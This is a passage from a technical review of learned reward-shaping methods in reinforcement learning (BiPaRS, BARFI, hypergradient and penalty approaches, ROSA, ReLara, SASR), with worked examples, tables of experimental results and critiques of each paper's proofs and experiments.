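
where the average is over the states and actions that the current policy visits. This is the ordinary policy gradient theorem with the shaper's parameters in place of the learner's. Q is the Q-function for the true reward, so the hint has no influence on how the shaper judges an action. The difficult part is d log π(a|s)/dx. The policy is the product of a training process, and the theorem simply assumes that this process responds smoothly to x.

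### Three estimates of the learner's response

Hu and colleagues propose three ways to estimate this response. Explicit mapping, which takes the least computation, gives the policy network the current weights as an extra input. It then differentiates the network's output with respect to that input, which takes computation proportional to the number of shaper parameters. This derivative measures how the present network's output changes with the weights it is given, but not how the learner's behavior would change after training on the new reward, which is the effect needed to update the shaper.

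The one-step version uses the meta-gradient described earlier, with z f as the added reward. Calculating it directly would require one number for every pair of policy and shaper parameters. Hu and colleagues multiply the terms in a different order, which reduces the computation per sample from the product of the two parameter counts to their sum. For a policy with 10,000 parameters and a shaper with 500, that is about 10,500 operations instead of 5 million.

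The incremental version also carries forward the effect of earlier weights, which the one-step version ignores. A policy with one parameter θ shows the difference. Suppose each update is

θ′ = θ + α(x − λθ),

so that x pulls θ upwards and the term λθ pulls it back. Training comes to rest at θ = x/λ. If D is the derivative of θ with respect to x, each update changes it to

D′ = (1 − αλ)D + α.

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, raising x by 1 moves the next value of θ by only 0.1 but moves the resting point by 2.

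| Updates counted | Effect of raising x by 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 1.99 |
| Training at rest | 2.00 |

The one-step version uses the first row of the table, while the incremental version uses each row in turn. For a neural network, the factor (1 − αλ) becomes a matrix containing second derivatives of the policy. Hu and colleagues give the computational complexity of this term as the number of samples times the cube of the number of policy parameters. They suggest using a small policy network, approximating the matrix with less computation, or leaving out the second derivatives.

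They left them out for Humanoid, the largest robot they tested, and also shrank its policy network. In the example, leaving them out changes the rule to D′ = D + α, which gives 10 after 100 updates when the correct answer is 1.99. Smaller steps can compensate for an error in the overall size of the shaper's gradient. But in a network with many parameters, the error differs between parameters and so also changes the gradient's direction.

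Both meta-gradient versions treat the episodes in a training batch as fixed, so their gradients omit the effect of the shaping weights on which states the policy visits during training.

### Good, bad and random hints

The main tests used CartPole with a true reward of −1 when the pole fell and zero otherwise. The shaping reward was 0.1 whenever the agent pushed in the direction the pole was leaning, which helps bring it upright. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Hu and colleagues trained PPO for 1.2 million steps with each method and averaged the results over 20 runs.

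With two possible actions, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps per episode, while every method that used the hint came close to 200. With continuous actions, the differences were small, and the average weight rose from 1.0 to 1.5 with the one-step version and to 1.8 with the incremental one.

The shaper had therefore identified the hint as useful, but strengthening it seems to have made little difference, since adding the hint with its weight fixed at 1 also worked well. At that weight, an agent could collect up to 20 from the hint in an episode, compared with a penalty of 1 for letting the pole fall.

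Hu and colleagues then gave the agent a shaping reward of −0.1 whenever it reduced the pole's angle. Performance stayed low throughout training when this harmful reward was simply added, and also under a method that converts any reward into a potential over states and actions. The BiPaRS weights became negative, which turned the penalty for a good push into a reward. With continuous actions, the two meta-gradient versions reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without a shaping reward, and explicit mapping reached 130. With two actions, the meta-gradient versions outperformed PPO without a shaping reward.

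A hint that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so reversing it works. However, for this test Hu and colleagues made the weights' learning rate 50 times higher than for the helpful hint so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who does not know whether a hint is good would not know which rate to choose. Hu and colleagues do not report how the higher rate performs with the helpful hint.

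In a follow-up test, new learners trained with fixed shaping weights from the harmful-hint experiment. They learned faster than the original learners and ended with better policies than PPO alone. This is good evidence that the weights had captured something useful about the task, and that the original learners had lost time while the shaper was still learning it. The new learners benefited from the 1.2 million steps of the earlier run, though.

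Random hints between −1 and 1 were harder to handle. All three versions beat the other shaping methods, and explicit mapping reached about 170 steps with continuous actions. But with two actions, all three reached only about 150 steps, some 20 fewer than PPO without hints. Hu and colleagues describe their method as able to ignore unhelpful rewards, but here it reduced the harm from them without eliminating it.

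### A hint that conflicts with the task

Five simulated robots provided a more difficult test. The true reward was the standard one for each robot, and the hint was

f(s, a) = w × (0.25 − average torque per joint),

with w chosen to match the scale of the true reward. It rewards gentle movement, which usually conflicts with moving well. Each method had 10 runs of 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million for the Walker2d robot.

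The clearest gain was on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the two meta-gradient versions did far better than the other methods. Their torque fell and then rose again, so they seem to have followed the shaping reward until the weights changed. The BiPaRS learners also increased their torque on Walker2d, while on Swimmer and HalfCheetah they reduced it more slowly than the other methods did.

The comparison methods all used the hint, as a reward, a potential or a limit on torque. Hu and colleagues list no PPO run without it, and they acknowledge that the hint made learning harder. The results therefore support learning weights for a bad hint over following it faithfully, but they do not establish that using such a hint is better than leaving it out.

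### One weight or many

In the basic CartPole tests, the hint was either always helpful or always harmful, so separate weights were unnecessary. Hu and colleagues replaced the weight network with a single number and repeated both tests with continuous actions. The single-weight version learned better and faster than every other method, including all three versions of BiPaRS.

The earlier example of two equally likely actions, worth 3 and 1, helps explain this. If f₁ and f₂ are the hints for the two actions, the meta-gradient is αf₁/8 for the weight on the better action and −αf₂/8 for the weight on the other. A single shared weight has a gradient of α(f₁ − f₂)/8. Every sample then helps estimate the same number, whereas a network's weight for each part of the state space is estimated from fewer samples.

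A single weight scales the shaping reward equally in every state, so it cannot correct one that is helpful in some states and harmful in others. Hu and colleagues tested this with a shaping reward that was positive for good pushes when the pole leaned right and negative for them when it leaned left. The three BiPaRS versions performed best, and the single weight did worse than before.

They also mapped the learned weights for 100 combinations of pole angle and cart position. The weights varied considerably with both, although the hint's quality depended only on the direction of the lean. Some of this variation may be noise, but cart position matters to the task because the episode ends if the cart moves too far from the centre.

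One weight is a good starting point if the designer expects the shaping reward to be uniformly good or bad. Separate weights are worth using when the shaping reward is likely to be wrong in particular situations, though a few weights for broad regions might be enough.

### Blended rewards and a shorter horizon

Gupta and colleagues give the shaper more freedom in their method, called BARFI. The learner trains on

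b(s, a) + c(s) × true reward + w(s) × hint,

where the shaper learns b, c and w. It can reweight the true reward as well as the hint, and the free term b can reward things that neither of them mentions. The true return still serves as the outer objective.

The shaper also learns the learner's discount factor, g, and pays a penalty for a large one:

choose the reward and g to maximize J(θ) − κg,

where θ is the policy that training produces and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Gupta and colleagues added the penalty because a shaper could otherwise ignore the hint completely and still have an optimal reward. With g close to zero, the learner considers only the next reward. If that reward is usually zero, as in a task with a distant goal, the learner cannot tell which action is best. The penalty therefore favours rewards that distinguish good actions from bad ones immediately, much as a potential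 equal to the optimal value function does.

The true return in the outer objective is discounted separately, so a smaller g does not change the task used to evaluate the shaper. Optimizing this objective could still favor a worse policy if it came with a smaller g. Since g lies between 0 and 1, reducing it can improve the objective by at most κ. Gupta and colleagues set κ to 0.25 in Mountain Car, where the largest possible return was 1, so in principle this tradeoff could have lowered the return by as much as 0.25.

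### Implicit gradients

BARFI uses an implicit gradient, which finds the effect of x on a fully trained learner without tracing the updates that led there. Let x now stand for all the shaper's parameters, and let Δ(θ, x) be the learner's average update. When training has converged, the average update is zero. If x changes slightly and the learner converges again, it is still zero. The two effects of x on Δ must therefore cancel:

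∂Δ/∂x + ∂Δ/∂θ × dθ/dx = 0,

which gives

dθ/dx = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂Δ/∂x.

Multiplying this by the true policy gradient gives the shaper's gradient. In the one-parameter example, Δ is proportional to x − λθ, so ∂Δ/∂θ is −λ, ∂Δ/∂x is 1, and the formula gives 1/λ = 2. This matches the last row of the table, and computing it doesn't require storing the earlier rows.

For a network, the matrix ∂Δ/∂θ is too large to invert directly. Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series whose terms require only matrix-vector products, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of parameters. They also built a version of BARFI that differentiates through every update, and its memory and computation grew with the number of updates.

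The series has to be short to keep computation low. The experiments used five passes, which produce six terms. In the example, six terms scaled by the step size of 0.1 give 0.53, exactly the effect of counting six updates, whereas a longer series would approach 2. The approximation is much better for parameters that settle quickly, but for slow ones it brings back the short horizon that implicit gradients are meant to avoid.

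The formula also assumes that the learner has converged. After each change in the reward, BARFI gives the learner 15 updates on stored episodes, starting from the previous policy. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough for convergence. They argue that a small change in the reward should only slightly move the point where the learner converges, so the learner should stay close to that point. If it does, the error has a known bound.

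That argument fails if a small change in the reward changes the best policy abruptly. For example, if two actions are worth 3 and 1, adding 1.9 to the worse action changes nothing for a perfect learner, but adding 2.1 reverses its choice. The outer objective is flat on both sides of a step, so its gradient doesn't show how to improve the reward. Gupta and colleagues smooth the step by penalizing large policy parameters or by rewarding randomness in the policy. In the one-parameter example, λ does this, and without it θ would never converge.

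### Correcting a biased learner

Gupta and colleagues claim that a learned reward can also correct faults in the learning algorithm. Most policy gradient methods discount the rewards that follow an action but do not discount the update for how late in the episode the action came. With γ = 0.99, the exact gradient multiplies the update for step 100 by 0.37, whereas the usual method gives it full weight. As a result, the usual update is not the gradient of any objective and can lead to a worse policy.

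They prove that some learned reward makes the usual update equal to the exact one on average. The proof sets the learner's discount factor to zero and chooses

learned reward = Q(s, a) × (discounted visits to s and a) / (undiscounted visits to s and a),

where Q belongs to the current policy and the true reward. The ratio shrinks the updates for situations that come late in an episode. A similar choice corrects for episodes that a different policy collected.

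This reward depends on the current policy, so the shaper would have to change it after every update. It also contains the policy's Q-values, and a shaper with access to them could train the policy with the correct formula instead. The proof therefore shows that a learned reward is flexible enough to remove the bias, but gives no reason to expect that BARFI will find such a reward. Gupta and colleagues similarly caution that a given network may not be able to represent it and that an optimizer may not find it.

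### BARFI's experiments

Gupta and colleagues tested good and bad hints in CartPole and Mountain Car. The good CartPole hint gave a reward of 5 for choosing the same action as a well-tuned controller and −1 otherwise, and the bad hint reversed the signs. In Mountain Car, a good hint rewarded pushing in the direction of travel, while a less reliable one rewarded speed. The highest possible scores were 500 in CartPole and 1 in Mountain Car.

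| Use of the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, reversed hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added to the true reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. When the hint was good, simply adding it worked at least as well, so BARFI's advantage is protection against a bad hint. The comparison doesn't include a learner trained on the true reward alone, so it can't show whether BARFI gained anything from the bad hints or only recovered from them.

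In CartPole, potential-based shaping failed with the good hint and succeeded with the bad one because the hint depended on the action. Using the hint as a potential changes the value of an action from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − f(s, a). This lowers the value of the controller's choice by 5 and raises that of the alternative by 1, so a good hint acts as a bad one and vice versa. To avoid this, the agent would have to add f(s, a) back when it compares actions. These two results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary potentials, which depend only on the state.

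The speed hint in Mountain Car does depend only on the state, and it failed as a potential too. This is unsurprising for a Monte Carlo policy gradient, because a potential doesn't change the average update.

In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal, a shaping reward of 50 for entering the central cell led ordinary learners to circle the centre. BARFI learned to penalize entering that cell. In another version, the shaping reward encouraged the agent to stay near the start but helped near the goal. BARFI learned weights that cancelled the misleading part, a correction that a single weight cannot make.

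For the simulated HalfCheetah robot, the true reward was forward movement, and the designer's shaping reward was a penalty for strong torques. All methods learned with the standard penalty. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty, only the two versions of BARFI made progress across 15 runs. They kept the discount factor fixed, so the result concerns only the reward weights.

BARFI has many more settings than the methods it was compared with, including the learning rates for the reward and the discount factor, the length of the series, and the number of updates between changes in the reward. The experiments, including the search for good settings, used about 15 years of single-thread processor time. The need for this search is a drawback, because BARFI is intended to save designers from tuning rewards by hand.

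### How the learner's data enters the gradient

BARFI's formula treats its stored episodes as fixed. A full gradient would also account for how a different reward leads to a different policy, which then collects different episodes. More recent theory on bilevel reinforcement learning includes this effect in the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the outer objective taken through the solution of the inner problem.

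Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, assume a learner with a bonus for randomness, or entropy, of strength τ. Such a learner has exactly one optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability

π*(a|s) = exp[(Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/τ],

where Q* and V* are the optimal values for the shaped reward including the bonus. This equation connects the reward directly to the trained policy, so the shaper needs neither a record of the training updates nor second derivatives. If the outer objective is the true return G over a fixed number of steps, their hypergradient becomes

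dJ/dx = (1/τ) × average of [G × Σ (dQ*(sₜ, aₜ)/dx − dV*(sₜ)/dx)].

The sum measures how changing x would alter the episode's probability. For a single weight on a hint, dQ*/dx is the expected total discounted hint after the action, and dV*/dx is the average expected total from that state. The weight therefore rises if episodes with a high true return contain actions that lead to more of the hint than usual. If the hint is a potential difference and terminal states have zero potential, every action leads to the same total and the gradient is zero.

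The size of the gradient depends heavily on τ. In the earlier example of two actions worth 3 and 1, with a hint of 1 for the better action and an initial weight of zero, the derivative of the true return with respect to the weight is about 0.21 when τ is 1, 0.07 when τ is 0.5, and 0.00000004 when τ is 0.1. A small τ leaves little randomness, so the learner already chooses the better action almost every time and the objective is nearly flat again. With a larger τ, part of the shaper's gain comes from outweighing the entropy bonus, which it could also do by multiplying the true reward by a larger number.

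Yang and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of episodes and did not test reward shaping. Their outer objective is how well the reward predicts which episode is better. The usual method fits the reward to the comparisons and then trains the policy, ignoring the reward's effect on which episodes the policy will produce. In the Atari game BeamRider, accounting for this effect raised the average score over five runs from 6,125 to 8,460, although the scores varied widely. The resulting reward predicted only about 54% of the comparisons correctly, against 85% for the usual method, so a reward can evidently train a policy well while describing the underlying preferences poorly.

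### Penalties in place of hypergradients

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid differentiating the trained policy altogether. They treat reward shaping as one case of a general problem and let the optimizer choose the policy and the reward together. In terms of the true return J and the shaped return, it maximizes

J(π) − λ × [best possible shaped return − shaped return of π].

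The bracket measures how far π is from solving the shaped task. If the penalty strength λ is large, π has to be nearly optimal for the shaped reward, as the two-level problem requires.

The gradient for a hint's weight then requires only a comparison of how much of the hint two policies collect. One is π, which the objective pulls towards a high true return, and the other is the best policy for the current shaped reward. The weight rises when π collects more of the hint and falls when it collects less. An optimizer can estimate both totals from ordinary episodes.

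The accuracy of the method depends on λ. If the true return always lies between −10 and 10, for example, λ must be at least 200 for the bound to keep the gap in shaped return to about 0.1. The bound on the number of updates grows in proportion to λ, so a more accurate solution takes longer. The optimizer must also find a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward in every round, which is a full reinforcement learning problem.

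### What the convergence proofs assume

Standard theory for implicit gradients requires the inner problem to have a single solution that moves smoothly with x. Reinforcement learning does not generally have this property, and Shen and colleagues concluded that implicit gradients are not well defined for it. PARL, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses them anyway and assumes the necessary conditions. According to Yang and colleagues, these include an invertible matrix of second derivatives and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For a loss L with minimum L*, the PL condition is

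½ × |gradient of L|² ≥ μ × (L − L*), for some fixed μ > 0.

The assumption means that the gradient can be small only when the learner is close to the best possible loss. This fails for a learner that has never reached a rare reward, because its gradient is almost zero although it is far from optimal. A good shaping reward can remove this plateau, but a weight near zero brings it back. The assumption is therefore least plausible in tasks with rare rewards, where designers most want shaping.

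Yang and colleagues do not need the PL condition, because the entropy bonus guarantees a single solution with a well-defined derivative. But their proofs cover only finite numbers of states and actions, with a policy that can choose any probabilities in each state. The proofs also require bounded rewards that vary smoothly with x, and a learner that comes close to its optimum in every round.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the approach to continuous states and actions and to policies, such as neural networks, that cannot represent every choice of probabilities. Because of this limit, some error remains however much data is used. Apart from that error, reducing the average squared hypergradient tenfold requires about 100 times as many samples, compared with about 1,000 times for the best earlier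 penalty method. The proof no longer assumes the PL condition for the outer objective, but still assumes it for the learner's loss. It also assumes that the learner's solution is isolated from other solutions and moves smoothly as x changes.

All these proofs concern the size of the hypergradient, so they guarantee only that the shaper approaches a point where small changes in x make little difference. That point may be a plateau with a poor true return. The proofs also assess the learner when it has nearly finished training, so they don't show whether a shaping reward speeds up learning, which is usually the reason for supplying one.

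An exact hypergradient can also be hard to use. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a test in which the inner agent faced a penalty of 30 for entering one zone. An optimizer given the agent's true reward had exploding gradients and got stuck in a poor solution. Lowering the penalty to 20 or 10 reduced the problem. An optimizer that estimated the agent's reward avoided the problem even at 30, apparently because its estimate smoothed out the steep change.

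## A second agent that supplies the shaping reward

A hypergradient requires a formula for how the learner responds to its reward, and evolutionary search requires many training runs. A shaper can avoid both requirements if it is a second reinforcement learning agent. Its actions set the shaping reward, and its own reward depends on how well the learner performs. The two agents train together in a single run, and each can use a standard algorithm.

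The shaper has a difficult credit assignment problem. A shaping reward affects the learner's behaviour only after the learner updates its policy, and many other shaping rewards contribute to the same update. The learner also keeps changing, so a reward that helped early in training may be useless later.

### ROSA's game

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues developed ROSA, a method in which a second agent, the shaper, supplies the shaping reward. They described it in 2021 in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Switching Controls* and published it in 2023 as *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*. ROSA treats training as a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents with separate rewards. The learner chooses every action in the environment, and the shaper affects only the learner's reward.

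In each state, the shaper first decides whether shaping should be on or off. If it is on, the shaper also chooses a number a(t), from which ROSA calculates the shaping reward. The shaper pays a fixed cost each time it switches shaping on, so it has a reason to shape only where this seems worthwhile. Its objective is

learner's return − switching costs + novelty bonuses.

The shaper receives a novelty bonus when the learner visits an unfamiliar state, and the bonus fades as the learner returns there. Because the bonus goes to the shaper, the learner has no direct incentive to seek novelty. ExploRS instead adds its exploration bonus to the learner's own reward.

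### A shaping reward made from successive actions

ROSA's shaping reward at step t is

F(t) = a(t) − a(t−1)/γ,

with the shaper's action set to zero before the episode starts. Discounting these rewards as the learner does gives

a(0) + γ[a(1) − a(0)/γ] + γ²[a(2) − a(1)/γ] + …

This sum telescopes, as it does for a potential. After step T, only γᵀa(T) remains, which vanishes in an endless task if the shaper's actions are bounded. The cancellation works for any sequence of numbers, so the shaper can choose its actions at random or change how it chooses them during training.

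If the shaper's action depends only on the state, so that a(t) = Φ(sₜ), then

F(t) = [γΦ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)]/γ.

This is the ordinary potential-based reward for the previous move, given one step late and divided by γ to offset the extra discounting. Because the shaper chooses a(t) before the learner's action takes effect, the shaping reward that arrives with an action does not reflect where that action led.

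A learner that bootstraps after a single reward gets no immediate help from such a signal. Suppose the learner can move to a state x, where the shaper's action is p, and all the shaper's other actions are zero. The episode continues for at least two moves after the learner reaches x. With the critic at zero, generalized advantage estimation gives the payment on leaving x a weight of γλ, and the repayment one step later a weight of (γλ)². The total effect on the estimated advantage of moving to x is

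γλp − (γλ)²p/γ = γλ(1 − λ)p.

For ordinary potential-based shaping, the effect is γ(1 − λ)p, so the delay multiplies this effect by λ. The table gives the effect of raising p by 1 when γ = 0.9.

| λ | Ordinary potential-based shaping | The same shaping one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the common setting of 0.95 the delay costs almost nothing, though there was little signal to lose.

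The algorithm that Mguni and colleagues published doesn't use this formula. It computes γa(t+1) − a(t), the ordinary form, which removes the delay. However, it uses a γ of 0.95 for the shaping reward and 0.99 for the learner's returns, so the terms no longer cancel exactly:

0.95a(t+1) − a(t) = [0.99a(t+1) − a(t)] − 0.04a(t+1).

The bracketed expression is potential-based, but the last term directly penalizes the learner for reaching states where the shaper's action is high. If that action stays at 1 for 100 steps, the discounted penalty totals about 2.5. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, that is easily enough to change which policy is best.

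### What is left when an episode ends

An episode that stops at step T leaves the learner with γᵀa(T). With γ = 0.9 and a final shaper action of 1, this is 0.81 if the episode ends at T = 2 and 0.35 if it ends at T = 10, so the learner gains by ending the episode early.

Suppose the learner can reach a worthless dead end at step 2 or a goal worth 1 at step 10. After discounting, the true returns are 0 and 0.35. If the shaper's last action is 1 in both cases, the shaped returns are 0.81 and 0.70, so the dead end becomes the better choice. A final action of −1 instead rewards the learner for delaying the end of the episode.

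ROSA partly deals with this by requiring the shaper's action to be zero whenever shaping switches on or off. For example, with γ = 0.9 and shaper actions of 0, 1 and 0, the payments are 0, 1 and −1.11. Their discounted sum is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

The condition doesn't help if the episode ends while shaping is still on. The appendix proof of policy invariance sums the rewards over infinitely many steps and doesn't treat finite episodes separately. The published algorithm also doesn't show the step that sets the action to zero. An implementation could set a(T) to zero for the final move, much as potential-based shaping requires a zero potential in terminal states. But the shaper often can't predict that a move will end the episode, so the training code would have to correct the final reward afterwards.

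*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) has the same oversight. It uses the negative distance to a goal as a potential and concludes that shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, without requiring the final potential to be zero.

### What the proofs say about learning speed

ROSA has two main propositions. The first is that policy invariance holds whatever the shaper does. The telescoping sum supports this for endless tasks and for episodes that end with a shaper action of zero. The second is that the learner eventually does at least as well on the true reward with the shaper as without it.

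A convergence theorem also shows that the two agents reach a stable point when they estimate values as weighted sums of fixed features. The remaining error depends on how well those features can represent the true values. Bahrpeyma credits ROSA with this result, under ROSA's assumptions about the game and the approximation, but does not count it among the methods that preserve the optimal policies exactly.

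None of these results gives the number of training steps needed. The proposition guarantees that the learner eventually does at least as well with shaping as without it, which is no improvement if it would have solved the task anyway. A shaper that slowed learning tenfold could still satisfy the proposition, so the claim that ROSA learns faster rests on the experiments.

The shaper also has little incentive in the game to provide useful rewards. If the learner's policy is fixed, the shaper's actions don't change which states the learner visits or which actions it takes, so they cannot affect the true return or the novelty bonus. If the shaping rewards also cancel, they add nothing to the shaped return. The shaper then controls only the switching cost, so its best response is never to switch shaping on.

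At a stable point, neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so shaping must be off. The learner then trains on the true reward, which is a good way for training to end, but any benefit from shaping has to come earlier, through the learner's updates. PPO, which ROSA's experiments used, keeps the learner's policy fixed while it collects a batch of experience, so a shaper trained on the returns in that batch will mostly credit its actions with events that would have happened anyway. A meta-gradient avoids this by calculating how the reward changes the learner's next update.

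The shaper might still learn something useful if its rewards don't cancel exactly, or if its critic learns patterns that happen to persist as the learner improves, but the theory gives no reason to rely on either.

### ROSA's experiments

Mguni and colleagues first tested ROSA on three mazes. In the first, the learner could stop at a poor goal or continue to a better one. With ROSA it almost always reached the better goal, and ROSA concentrated the shaping rewards along the route there. The second maze had two rooms joined by a gateway, with a small penalty for each step until the learner reached the goal. ROSA solved it while the comparison methods failed, and it placed much of its shaping reward around the gateway.

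The third maze had a large empty area. Random network distillation (RND) rewards a learner for reaching states where a network predicts poorly, a sign that the states are unfamiliar. This bonus drew the learner into the empty area, whereas ROSA's shaper learned to leave most of that area unrewarded. The result supports giving the novelty bonus to the shaper, since the learner can then explore without being rewarded for novelty itself.

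The larger tests were Cartpole with a penalty only when the pole fell, the Atari games Gravitar and Solaris, and Super Mario. The comparison methods included plain PPO, the curiosity methods RND and ICM, the learned reward of Zheng and colleagues, and BiPaRS. ROSA clearly beat the best of these on Cartpole and Gravitar, and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario. On Solaris, RND and ICM started well but got worse, while ROSA stayed fairly steady.

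Plain PPO had no exploration bonus, so part of ROSA's advantage could come from its shaper's novelty bonus. In a grid-world ablation, ROSA learned best when the shaper had an RND bonus and less well with a simpler bonus based on visit counts. It still beat plain PPO without any novelty bonus, so the bonus cannot explain the whole improvement, at least in that environment.

The switching cost also needed careful tuning. In the grid world, ROSA worked well only when the cost was between about −0.1 and −0.01. If the cost is too small, the shaper adds rewards almost everywhere, and if it is too large, the shaper rarely acts. The right value presumably depends on the size of the true reward, which varies between tasks. Someone using ROSA to avoid designing a shaping reward may have to search for a good switching cost instead.

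### ReLara, an assistant without a potential

Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, kept the two-agent structure but dropped the potential form. Their method is called ReLara. The shaper observes the state and the learner's action, then suggests a reward within a fixed range. The learner trains on

true reward + β × suggested reward,

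where β is 0.2 by default. The shaper trains on the true reward alone, without a switching cost or a novelty bonus.

ROSA's shaper benefits when the learner does well, so the game between them is not zero-sum. Ma and colleagues wrongly say it is when they contrast ROSA's agents with their own cooperative ones.

They also say that ReLara keeps the optimal policy consistent with the task because it introduces no extra objective. Training the shaper on the true reward gives it the right objective, but the learner still optimizes the sum of both rewards. If a suggested reward could reach 1, collecting it forever with a weight of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99 would be worth 0.2/0.01 = 20, compared with at most 1 for reaching a goal once. Nothing in ReLara rules this out. The ReLara paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof that the two agents converge together, and Bahrpeyma also finds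 no invariance theorem.

ReLara's shaper has a critic that estimates the future true return from a state, an action and a suggested reward. The shaper learns to suggest rewards for which this estimate is high. This should work if, as the formal model assumes, each suggested reward changes the learner's policy and so affects what happens next.

The published algorithm breaks that link. The learner stores each move without its suggested reward, and when it later trains on the move, it draws a fresh suggestion from the current shaper. The original suggestion goes only into the shaper's memory, where the critic associates it with true rewards that the suggestion didn't help produce.

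For the same state, action and learner, suggestions of 1 and −1 would lead to the same future, so an accurate critic would assign them equal values and give the shaper no training signal favoring either. The shaper can learn a preference only from errors in the critic or from coincidences of timing. For example, suggestions that are more common late in training will coincide with a more skilled learner.

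The shaper seems to learn something. In MountainCar, the rewards it suggested were random at first but were higher near the goal by step 100,000. Ma and colleagues argue that the early randomness is useful too, because it pushes the learner's policy in many directions before the learner has found any true reward. They did not test a shaper that stayed random throughout training, so it is unclear how much of ReLara's improvement depends on what the shaper learned.

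### ReLara's results, and a second test of ROSA

The experiments covered ten continuous control tasks in which the learner received a reward of 1 only when it met the objective. Training lasted a million steps, or 300,000 for MountainCar. The table shows episode returns averaged over all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as final performance. ReLara's learner uses soft actor-critic (SAC).

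| Task | ReLara | ROSA | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntStand | 28.66 | 3.80 | 15.93 | 4.54 |
| AntSpeed | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AntFar | 67.77 | 4.71 | 9.64 | 6.33 |
| AntVeryFar | 64.07 | 0.64 | 20.73 | 1.80 |
| WalkerKeep | 77.14 | 32.14 | 70.96 | 33.77 |
| HumanKeep | 160.31 | 152.38 | 4.59 | 138.13 |
| HumanStand | 29.72 | 8.55 | 9.31 | 8.36 |
| RobotReach | 103.56 | 0.27 | 45.03 | 110.44 |
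| RobotPush | 58.71 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar | 0.89 | −0.90 | −0.05 | 0.93 |

ReLara had a higher average than SAC on every task, although the difference on WalkerKeep was smaller than the standard errors. Some of the other gains are too large to be due to chance. In RobotPush, where an arm has to push a cube to a target, SAC by itself learned almost nothing. ReLara outperformed all six other methods on eight tasks, but RND nearly matched it on HumanKeep.

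In this independent test, ROSA scored below plain PPO on six of the ten tasks and failed on RobotReach and MountainCar, where PPO succeeded. Policy invariance does not prevent this. The test may still be unfair to ROSA, since the developers of a competing method ran it and do not report tuning ROSA's switching cost for these tasks. Even so, the results cast doubt on whether ROSA's gains on mazes and games carry over to robots.

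Ma and colleagues describe ReLara as generally robust to changes in β. Their own figures show otherwise for two of the hardest tasks:

| β | AntVeryFar | RobotPush |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 64.07 | 58.71 |
| 0.3 | 39.06 | 5.58 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 13.93 | 0.11 |

With a β of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.5, ReLara did worse than SAC alone on both tasks. But on AntStand and RobotReach, ReLara beat SAC at every value of β. The default of 0.2 was best or tied for best on six of the ten tasks, so the main comparison shows ReLara at a favourable setting.

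In one of two ablations, the shaper could see the state but not the learner's action, so its suggested rewards could not directly favour a good move. The average return fell from 58.71 to 2.22 on RobotPush and from 103.56 to 48.42 on RobotReach, but rose slightly on WalkerKeep and HumanStand.

In the other ablation, the learner received suggested rewards during only half of training. On all ten tasks, it did better with them in the first half than in the second, which fits the idea that shaping mainly helps a learner get started. But removing them halfway still reduced performance compared with keeping them throughout. On RobotReach, it cut the average return by about half, to 52.52. Apparently, the learner either hadn't acquired a policy it could keep improving with the true reward alone or adjusted badly to the sudden change in its rewards.

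ReLara is intended for tasks with rare rewards and, according to its paper, could be redundant or even harmful elsewhere. For example, if the true reward for a standing task were already the height of the robot's body, the second agent's suggested rewards could interfere with early learning.

### Later shaping agents

The group behind ReLara has developed it in two directions. *Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one shaper for several tasks, each with its own learner. The shaper can then transfer what it learns in one task to the others, much as a potential learned across a family of tasks does. The shaper's rewards still don't take the form of a potential, which would limit how they change each task.

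*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes the second agent. Its method, SASR, estimates how often states like the current one have led to success and draws the shaping reward from a probability distribution around that estimate. The distribution is wide at first, which makes the rewards nearly random, and narrows as data accumulates. In a task where a four-legged robot had to stand up, the rewards came to follow the height of its body.

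SASR thus reproduces ReLara's progression from random to informative rewards without a shaper that has to learn by trial and error. The SASR paper says ReLara's separate black-box agent needs more iterations to converge, and in MountainCar, ReLara took longer to explore the goal side. ReLara still did better on RobotReach, where the target moves between episodes. The paper attributes this to ReLara's access to the learner's actions, which matches the earlier ablation.

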